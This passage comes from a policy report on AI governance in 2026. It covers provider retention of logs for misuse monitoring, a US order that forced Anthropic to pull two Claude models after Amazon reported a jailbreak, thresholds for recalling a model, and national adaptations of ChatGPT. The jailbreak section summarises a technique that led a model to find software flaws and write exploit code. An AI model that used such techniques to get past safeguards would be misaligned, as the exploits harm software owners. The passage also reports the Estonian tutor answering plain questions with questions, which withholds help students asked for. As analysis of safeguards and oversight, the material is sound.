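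Anthropic could also use the stored records to look for past attacks. If it learned of a new attack method from customers whose logs it still holds, it could add the method to its scanning software and search the previous 30 days of records in every customer's storage. Zero retention makes that impossible. Neither company has promised such searches in its announcement, but Anthropic's design seems to allow them. Routine searches would restore much of the ability to review earlier requests, at least for methods the company already knew about.

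OpenAI's Private Retention may be weaker in this respect, even though the records are on its own servers. OpenAI says its software may review flagged content and a sample of other requests under the policy that covers its main endpoint for new applications. Its public guide doesn't give the sample's size. If it were one request in ten, the 10 examples in each separate log would shrink to one on average. A sample that measures common problems well can still miss a rare one.

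### The rollout and the missing test

Neither system had much of a track record by late November 2026. OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September, and by 23 November its guide offered Private Safety Processing to zero-retention customers who set up their own storage and met further technical requirements. Metz reported that Anthropic planned to release an early version of its system that day. Two days later, Anthropic's documentation still gave 30-day retention as the rule and allowed zero retention only with the company's express permission. Neither company has said how many customers use its system.

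While customers wait, Anthropic is offering eligible organisations zero retention on Fable for their internal business applications. The offer, which began in September, now includes Fable 5.2 but none of the Mythos models. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. For customers who use Fable 5 and 5.1 through Amazon, the offer can run until 31 December 2026 under the terms published with Fable 5.1.

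Anthropic had argued that it could not catch the most sophisticated misuse by checking each exchange and then discarding it. It has temporarily returned to roughly that arrangement for these customers on some of its most capable models. It still runs real-time classifiers and can withdraw the offer if it finds misuse. Under its general zero-retention terms, it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged exchanges for up to two years. Restricting the offer to internal applications excludes the public but does not address stolen employee credentials, which Anthropic gave as a reason for the logs. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic did not want to lose regulated customers for several months while it finished the replacement.

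No independent test of either system appears to be public. The evidence so far consists of the companies' descriptions and endorsements from customers who helped with the design. Anthropic worked with more than 100 such customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes their input as design feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. These buyers can judge whether the storage and keys meet their rules, but not how many attacks a pooled log would have caught, because none of them can see the others' traffic.

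An outside evaluator could measure how keeping logs separate affects detection by planting a simulated campaign in accounts at several willing customers. The evaluator would run the same software on the separate logs and on a pooled copy, then compare how many attacks it found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. The test should include a slow campaign and a method the software had never seen, since detection from separate logs is likely to be worst in those cases. The traffic could be entirely artificial, so no customer would have to share its real records.

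## The US order that shut two Claude models worldwide

Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on the results, and the most drastic action is to withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers worldwide in a single evening, three days after launching them, although the US government had ordered it only to block foreigners from using them.

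### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the US Treasury secretary on Thursday to warn that people could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards with unusual prompts. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat.

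The formal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under it, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees.

| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
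|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts Mythos for listed organisations; Fable stays restricted |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

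Press accounts disagree about how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026) reported two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Sobhan (2026) reported about three in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable was suspended for a little over 18 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 15:50 Tokyo time on 1 July, which was 2:50 am in Washington. Two weeks is correct only for Mythos at the American organisations that Commerce exempted on 26 June.

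S&P Global (2026) called the outcome a partial reversal, while Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls on both models. The accounts may differ because of who could use Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Texas also counted as a foreign person.

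Business accounts make the problem harder, because a company's staff may hold a dozen nationalities and share one access key. If the company has built Claude into its own product, Anthropic may know nothing about the product's users. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked its business customers to check their own users, but the letter allowed no time for that.

Commerce later avoided the difficulty by naming organisations instead of sorting individuals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June exempted the entities listed in an annex and their foreign employees. A provider can easily check an account against a list. This worked for Mythos, which had only a small number of vetted users, but would be a slow way to reopen a product on general sale.

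The order also depended on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code changed hands. Under that reading, a foreign customer's use of a model through an API was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The new reading makes API access the easiest form of access for Washington to stop.

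Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so the court may never rule on that question.

### Regional hosting made no difference

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had offered Fable in its Northern Virginia and Stockholm regions since launch. On the night of the order, it told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Customers using the Stockholm region lost the model too, because the order was addressed to an American company and covered foreigners wherever they were, regardless of where the servers were located.

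This was an imperfect test of regional processing, because AWS may have processed some requests sent to Stockholm elsewhere. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists only American and global routes for one of the two services that carried the model. But Amazon revoked access in every region, so a request processed entirely in Sweden would also have failed.

Regional customers also could not be sure of getting the same service back. On 1 July, Classmethod found Fable listed in five Amazon regions (three in the United States, plus Ireland and Tokyo), but not in Stockholm. The successful test used a route within the United States, while the global route returned errors.

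A copy on a disconnected machine would have kept running. Its operator might still have had a legal problem, because the order also required licences for re-export and for transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic sold Fable only through hosted services, so no customer had such a copy.

Customers kept access to every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable's filters block. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few institutions could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do far more harm.

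### What the jailbreak unlocked

Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

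If those results are right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to another model that afternoon. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment that would confirm or refute it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said such assessments are made at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers have tested Fable's old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong. They could still think one gap was serious, but outsiders cannot tell without a published evaluation.

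The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way around Fable's filters adds little to what Mythos's approved users can do. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a motive that would better explain Mythos's inclusion. So would one of the legal grounds in the letter, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

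The two sides also disagree about who refused to cooperate. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release and gave only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. These accounts are largely compatible, since Amodei may well have declined to withdraw a product without written evidence, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to deal with a threat.

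### Withdrawal as a safety recall

Whatever its merits, the order showed that recalling a hosted model works. Anthropic stopped all use of Fable, including use through other companies' clouds, less than five hours after the letter arrived, and no customer was left with a working copy. A carmaker recalling cars with faulty brakes, by contrast, has to trace each car and persuade its owner to bring it in.

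Like the shutdown, the fix applied to every user. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique and deployed it before Fable returned. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If the model's weights had been published, anyone could have run it without the classifier.

Fast updates would matter most with what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. No tester had found one for Fable by the end of June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. If one worked on the first try and spread online, attackers could use it against thousands of targets while operators of separate installations were still arranging an update.

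The June recall was also very broad. Everyone who used Fable for translation or medical paperwork lost it over a problem with cybersecurity prompts. Blocked Fable requests already go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could in principle have sent all cybersecurity work to the older model for two weeks and kept the rest of the service running. The order didn't provide for this because it restricted access by nationality rather than type of use. It also hurt defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

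A recall power therefore needs a threshold for using it. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find the technique

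How serious Amazon's jailbreak looks depends on the weighting. On Anthropic's evidence, it scores low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. It probably scores high on ease of use, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which doesn't take much skill. An official who cares most about how quickly a technique could spread might want to act on it, while an engineer who cares about added capability would not.

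The companies writing this scale also sell the models it would restrict. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic commits to starting "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but not to withdrawing the model.

### The kill switch and those outside the decision

People abroad paid more attention to the US government's power to shut off models than to the jailbreak. On 17 June, the Carnegie Endowment and a Stanford programme held a workshop on AI sovereignty with experts from industry, universities and civil society. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (Stanford FSI), reports that the main international concern was a US "kill switch" over models that other countries use.

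Two members of the Digital India Foundation, a think tank, wrote in Mint that the order treated a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin alike, and that a provider's home government can force it to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to the country using it. They recommend that India run small, specialised models of one to 13 billion parameters in an isolated data centre. They would accept foreign chips there because they think it matters more who holds the data and the keys.

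Americans had some means of challenging the decision. A bipartisan group of four House members wrote to ask Commerce for its legal basis, its technical evidence and its criteria for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing the implications. According to The Irish Times, US officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

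Amazon's commercial position in the affair is hard to classify. It has invested in Anthropic and earns money from Claude on its cloud, but it also develops its own models. The shutdown cost it Claude sales and removed competitors to those models.

OpenAI was the rival best placed to gain from Fable's absence, but it soon faced limits too. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step". A foreign buyer who dropped Anthropic for OpenAI would still have been subject to the same authorities.

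Investors worried about foreign sales. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned the order was "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proved more than temporary. The order also conflicted with the administration's own policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme, created in July 2025, that bundles American chips, tools and models for sale to allies.

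### Did anyone change their plans?

Most of the foreign reaction is advice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that foreign governments might take the order as a warning not to build on American AI, but it doesn't report what any of them did. The Mint article says what India should do. The measures it lists, such as expanding state-backed computing from about 10,000 to 40,000 graphics processors, belong to programmes with their own history, so they can't count as a response to the June order.

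The Stanford memo goes a little further, concluding that the episode strengthened the case for sovereignty. But it names no government that cancelled a contract or moved to another supplier, and it finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A government alarmed that the US can shut off a model may still have nothing to replace it with. Later sections cover Ukraine's response and European procurement, which may provide firmer evidence.

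Nearly all the documented changes are American. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the government's testers and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. OpenAI carried out its release in stages. Outside the US, the clearest change in the opening weeks was that Amazon listed Fable in Tokyo and Ireland when the model returned. This shows that Amazon expected demand, but it is little evidence of what buyers intended.

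### Who should have the last word

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objects that this order did not come from a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Kessler confirmed part of that complaint when he told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

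A wider dispute concerns whether providers and their home states should decide at all. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares giving final authority to the provider with giving it to the deployer, the organisation that uses a model and answers for the results. Wang, of the company Ond Holdings, argues for a particular scheme in which deployers approve and record what AI agents do.

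The provider's claim to authority is that it runs the tests, sees new capabilities first and can act before they spread. But the deployer knows its own contracts, regulators and customers, and it suffers the consequences when something goes wrong. Wang therefore describes a provider that overrules the deployer as having "authority without consequence".

That argument holds for ordinary business decisions but is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. If a thief uses a law firm's key to attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on people with no connection to the firm, and the firm may not know that an attack has happened.

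Wang settles on a division of labour in which providers keep strong control over what the most capable models can do, and deployers decide whether a particular action goes ahead. For example, Anthropic would decide whether Fable writes exploit code, and a hospital would decide whether Fable's draft letter goes to a patient. Wang shows that public rules already tend towards this division. EU law, for instance, makes deployers responsible for overseeing and monitoring high-risk systems and for keeping their logs.

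A withdrawal doesn't fit this scheme because it is a decision about capability that also overrides every deployer at once. A duty to supervise a system doesn't include a right to keep it, just as a hospital is responsible for the drugs it prescribes but cannot stop a regulator from recalling one. However, a drug regulator normally answers to the country whose patients lose the drug. The US government, which ordered the June withdrawal, answers to American voters, and the hospital in Nairobi had no say. Wang's complaint about authority without consequence therefore applies even more to the provider's home state than to the provider, which at least loses the customers it cuts off.

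The Stanford memo discusses a possible bargain in which the United States would offer assured access to its best models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. The obstacles it lists are that many countries don't trust American assurances, and that those without minerals, energy or a large market to bargain with could do little to enforce them. The memo doesn't settle what would happen in an emergency. Either the United States would have to give up the ability to recall a model suddenly, or buyers would still depend on its judgment of what counts as an emergency.

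A published threshold and a duty to show the evidence to affected governments would narrow that gap without slowing a real recall by much. The United States has so far taken a different approach. Its June executive order made early government access to new models voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't grant it. That gives providers good reason to grant access, but it is too vague for a foreign ministry to plan around.

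## OpenAI for Countries: local versions under one set of rules

The June order showed how fully a foreign buyer can depend on an American provider. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025. Governments that join accept that dependence in return for a model adapted to their language, laws and institutions. OpenAI keeps the model and decides how much a government may change it.

### What governments sign up for

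OpenAI (2025) presented the programme as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. It offered to help countries build data centres at home, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up a fund for start-ups with local money and its own. Partner countries would in turn invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI would coordinate with the US government on the deals, and it said the aim was to spread "democratic AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions.

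Few countries have taken the whole package. By January 2026 eleven had signed up, each on different terms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres and become the centres' first customer. In South Korea it was discussing a flood-warning system with the water authority. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives by June. About half involved Stargate, and six were only about education. By then OpenAI had begun to distance itself from some large data-centre projects and had shelved the one in Britain.

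The agreement with Chile, from November 2026, is even more limited. The US Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, supports it through an export programme. OpenAI will explore training for civil servants, advice to the science ministry and help for start-ups, but the memorandum commits nobody to invest or buy anything, and a joint task force still has to agree a workplan. The number of partner countries is therefore a poor guide to how many local versions of ChatGPT exist.

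### Estonia's school tutor

Estonia has the best-documented local version. In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced a plan to give AI tools to 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 from September 2025, through its AI Leap programme. But schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching. Estonia changed the law in December, and students got the application, called ITI, in late January 2026.

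ITI runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, but behaves differently. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study of the programme, gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, while ITI replies with questions about what it is for and whether the student is short of time. ITI answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as whether it prompts students to explain their reasoning. The programme continuously tests ITI against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short.

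This can be tiresome. ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* describes how a journalist asked ITI for the writer Eduard Vilde's pseudonyms and got questions about why they wanted to know. Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, conceded that a plain answer is sometimes better. Students quoted in ERR's *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat* said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it gets to the answer faster.

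By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used ITI each week. The programme has since expanded to every upper secondary grade and to vocational schools, yet ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that only about 3,200 students use it weekly, roughly one in six of those with a licence. It is not yet known whether ITI improves learning. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and expects to finish its analysis by the end of the year.

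Estonia has also decided for itself who may see misuse. According to Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a new law treats a student's chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent, even after a worrying message. ITI is supposed to recognise warning signs and direct the student to Estonian support services. A school therefore can't investigate a worrying chat the way a bank can investigate an alert from Anthropic's monitoring system. That may be the right trade-off for a 16-year-old who confides in a chatbot, but it relies heavily on the model's judgement.

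The agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and AI Leap is inviting bids of up to €2 million to run the service from March 2027 to August 2028. The supplier must start with at least 20,000 student and 10,000 teacher accounts. At the maximum price, that is about €67 per account, or €3.70 a month, including the educational adaptations and support. OpenAI could presumably bid again.

The tender shows how much of a local version belongs to the country. Estonia can take its 19 criteria, teaching materials and research findings to another supplier, but not the model or any extra training OpenAI has given it. It can probably reuse much of the system instructions, which AI Leap's own team helps refine. These are the standing text that sets out how a model should behave before a student types anything. A new supplier's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the team would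 have to test it against all 19 criteria again.

AI Leap had commissioned a study of such risks from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The 12 risks that AI Leap lists from the study include a supplier raising its price, a service failing during the school year, and "value drift", in which a foreign-controlled application passes on values at odds with those of the Estonian state. The list also includes the risk that an application built on Estonian skills and infrastructure would be worse and less secure than a foreign one.

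### The UAE's unconfirmed version

The UAE partnership is far larger and much less open. G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, is building a one-gigawatt data-centre campus as part of Stargate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. G42 is therefore close to both the UAE government and one of OpenAI's investors.

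Albergotti (2026) reported on 6 February, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that OpenAI and G42 were working on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him it was for the country's government. People familiar with the project said it would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That last claim rests on a single unnamed source, and OpenAI may not have agreed to what the UAE wanted.

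OpenAI published its localisation policy on the same day. It named Estonia as a pilot and otherwise mentioned only "other countries". By late November, neither OpenAI nor G42 appeared to have announced a finished version for the UAE government.

Through the partnership, the UAE is also in the first group of OpenAI's schools programme, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, and OpenAI runs a few of its models in the country, as described earlier. Neither is a national ChatGPT, and local processing doesn't change what a model will say about politics.

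The UAE also has adapted models that don't carry the ChatGPT name. Inception42, part of G42, worked with Microsoft on Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and businesses. They made it by further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Arabic material about language, culture and safety, according to Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*. In October 2026, Inception42 and an Abu Dhabi university launched Jais 3, the latest in the UAE's own family of Arabic models. If OpenAI refused to build a political line into a model, the UAE would have other models to try, though probably less capable ones.

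### What OpenAI will and won't adapt

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) bases the localisation policy on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some of the Spec's principles are red lines for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says it won't let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic life. Another principle commits the company to protecting users' privacy.

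OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to reliable information that matters for their safety. Localisation may change language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also label anything added.

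Albergotti gives the hypothetical case of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. Suppose a user there asks ChatGPT how gay rights have changed in Europe. A full answer would describe court rulings, marriage laws and the groups that campaigned for them. Suppose also that OpenAI's lawyers conclude that the ban covers the part about campaign groups. The table applies the policy to five ways of changing the answer. The last column is about a chatbot that a ministry has built on OpenAI's API.

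| Change | In ChatGPT | In the ministry's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language and familiar legal terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves out the campaign groups and tells the user | Allowed if the law requires it | Allowed, but OpenAI doesn't promise the notice |
| Leaves them out without telling the user | Breaks the promise on omissions | The promise doesn't apply |
| Claims that no European country allows gay marriage | Breaks the promise on facts | The promise doesn't apply, though the red line on manipulation might |
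| Passes the user's name to police who arrest gay people | Crosses the red line on persecution | Crosses the same red line |

Even the permitted omission is hard to reconcile with the promise about balance. A history of gay rights that leaves out the people who campaigned for them gives a different picture, even with a notice at the end. OpenAI seems to regard disclosure as the remedy. Disclosure does have an advantage over silent censorship, because users learn that something is missing and can look elsewhere.

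The notice may also be hard to deliver reliably. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through post-training (further training of a finished model) because building a new model for each country would cost too much. A separate filter can add a notice whenever it deletes a paragraph, but a model trained to avoid a subject may produce a less complete answer with nothing deleted to trigger the notice. OpenAI would therefore have to train the model to recognise and report its own omissions. Vague laws make this harder. If it is unclear exactly what counts as "promotion", a cautious company will probably remove more than a court would require.

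### When somebody else builds the service

OpenAI applies the Model Spec everywhere, including to a ministry's chatbot, and can act against a customer that breaks its terms. But it makes some specific promises, to present facts in a balanced way and to show when something has been left out, only for the products it offers directly to consumers. A ministry could tell its chatbot to avoid criticism of the government, and citizens might never know about the instruction.

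The red line on manipulation could stop the worst of this, but OpenAI would have to decide when one-sided information becomes manipulation. That is easy for a fake news campaign but difficult for a tourist office that never mentions prisons. OpenAI would also have to detect the manipulation. If the ministry had zero data retention, OpenAI wouldn't keep the ordinary conversations that might reveal a pattern, and a classifier built to detect weapons or hacking is unlikely to flag an instruction to be polite about the government.

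It is less clear whether OpenAI's consumer promises would cover a special version for the UAE government, which OpenAI would help build but officials would use. On a strict reading, OpenAI could give this chatbot a political line without breaking those promises, as long as the chatbot stayed within the red lines and the rest of the Model Spec. OpenAI could close this gap by extending the promise about omissions to every version it builds for a government.

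### Which countries get which models

A country's service can also differ because OpenAI withholds a model. In a security statement from May 2025, OpenAI said that nobody would get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. This requirement applies to staff and organisations that could reach the systems themselves, such as engineers in a partner's data centre, and not to ordinary users such as Estonian students.

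OpenAI added that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and that it would evaluate each deployment's risks beforehand. It makes these evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating how dangerous a model's capabilities are. It also said it was working with the US officials responsible for export controls.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and two foreign data centres where it might run. One has strong physical security and staff vetted by OpenAI. At the other, a contractor with ties to a foreign intelligence service could reach the servers. OpenAI approves the first site and refuses the second. The second country can keep using an older model at home or, if OpenAI and the US government allow it, send requests abroad to the new one. A ministry whose rules forbid sending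 data abroad can use only the older model.

OpenAI would have a good safety reason for such a refusal, since it could never recall stolen weights. But countries with less money for secure buildings, or worse relations with Washington, would wait longest for models that could help them defend their own networks. They also couldn't easily challenge the decision, because the statement sets no threshold that a site has to meet and describes no appeal.

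The short list of models in the UAE would fit this pattern, but OpenAI hasn't given security as the reason. Limited hardware, low demand or a slow rollout would produce the same list. Meinhardt and colleagues warn more broadly that partner countries' access could become tied to US interests, and that these countries would have no practical way to leave if OpenAI became their only source of the best models. Estonia is in a better position than most because it gave its teachers both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and is now inviting bids for the student service.

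### Do safeguards survive translation and retraining?

A common set of rules is of little use if a model follows it in English but not in Estonian. The localisation policy comes with no test results by language, and the evidence from Estonia and the UAE is indirect.

Seraj's developers claim that leading models still have safety gaps in Arabic, but they are selling a product meant to fix the problem, so the claim needs independent support. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026) cites research that compared 19 open models in five Arabic dialects, including Emirati and Moroccan, and found substantial differences in performance between dialects. A model that misreads a dialect could plausibly miss a dangerous request in it, but it might also misread the request too badly to give useful help with it. The research measured how well the models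 handled each dialect, and the 19 criteria in Estonia measure good tutoring. None of this shows whether ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests equally well in English, Estonian and Emirati Arabic.

A proper test has to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the local adaptation, because the remedies differ. If the model refuses poorly in Estonian even before adaptation, it needs better safety training in Estonian, for every user. The adaptation has damaged something if refusals weaken only in the adapted version. Testers could put the same 1,000 harmful requests to the general and the adapted model in both languages. The refusal counts below are invented.

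| | English | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 980 | 950 |
| Adapted model | 975 | 900 |

Here, the general model refuses 30 fewer harmful requests in Estonian than in English, and adapting it reduces its refusals in English by 5. If the two effects added up, the adapted model would refuse 945 requests in Estonian. It refuses 900, so 45 more harmful requests get through than the two effects together would explain. A developer that tested the adapted model only in English would see only 5 fewer refusals and might approve it for Estonian schools.

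The testers would also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Native speakers should check the translations and at least some of the answers, since an automated grader may share the model's weakness in the language. For Arabic, the dialect research suggests testing each dialect separately. The testers would have to repeat the test after every major update, because OpenAI could replace the underlying model without changing the local instructions.

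### Serving users or serving governments

Some local adaptation helps users and can make them safer. Visak points out that advice to call 911 is no use to an Estonian teenager, who needs 112 and the name of a local youth service. A model adapted to the Estonian curriculum can also produce better exercises. A provider that insisted on identical behaviour everywhere would have to refuse these changes.

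The unadapted model isn't neutral either. Its developers chose its training data and how it behaves, mostly with other countries in mind. This is the worry behind "value drift". In *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*, Sutrop, who led the Tartu study, ties the choice of an application for schools to the kind of people and society that education shapes. From Estonia's point of view, refusing to adapt the model would leave a company in San Francisco to decide such questions for Estonian schools.

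But the methods that teach a model the local dialect can also teach it to praise the local ruler. Once OpenAI has shown that it can tune ChatGPT for a country, it can no longer tell a government that such a request is technically impossible. A government that provides land, power and investment is also in a strong position to insist. When OpenAI launched the programme, its examples of democratic AI included preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Its first major Stargate partner abroad was the UAE, which the research group Freedom House rates as "not free". Meinhardt and colleagues report OpenAI's answer that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. That is possible, but OpenAI would need to show a case in which a partner loosened its restrictions, and the reported wish for a loyal chatbot suggests the opposite.

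Albergotti doubts that governments can control chatbots as well as they controlled social media. A model's answers vary, users can jailbreak it, and dissidents can share small open-weight models that run on a phone. This makes determined users harder to censor, but it gives much less protection to an official who uses the approved chatbot at work and has no reason to suspect that its answers are slanted.

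To judge whom a local version serves, it helps to know whether users can leave it and whether outsiders can examine how it was changed. Estonian students can go back to ordinary ChatGPT, and many do. OpenAI also plans to keep the global version available in the UAE, subject to local law. AI Leap paid for a critical study of its own application and put the 12 risks it identified on its website. If OpenAI published the instructions and test results for each national version, researchers could ask the Estonian and UAE versions the same political questions and compare their answers with the general model's.

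## Partner-operated and disconnected clouds: who installs the next update

OpenAI can change the model behind Estonia's school tutor without anyone in Estonia installing anything, because OpenAI hosts the model. In a partner-operated cloud, a local company has to install the change. In a disconnected cloud, local staff also have to carry it in by hand, because there is no network link. Both arrangements protect buyers from a supplier that might cut them off or read their files, but they also delay fixes when the supplier finds a flaw.

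### What has launched

In September 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for government employees that it planned with Microsoft and the German software company SAP. The service is meant to run on SAP's public-sector Delos Cloud. According to SAP (2025), Delos runs on Microsoft's Azure, so the service would combine an American model, American cloud software and a German operator.

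The companies planned to launch in 2026. They don't appear to have announced a launch by late November, though they could have started quietly with a few agencies. Delos is looking for customers. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026) reports that a consulting firm signed up in June to help public bodies move to it. It is unclear which OpenAI models Delos will run.

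That same month, SAP (2026) announced that, after an evaluation of about 12 months, Germany's information-security office had authorised a different platform, SAP Cloud Infrastructure, to handle "restricted" government documents. SAP develops this platform itself from open-source software. A German ministry that wants OpenAI's models and one that wants a cloud built without American software may therefore end up on separate platforms.

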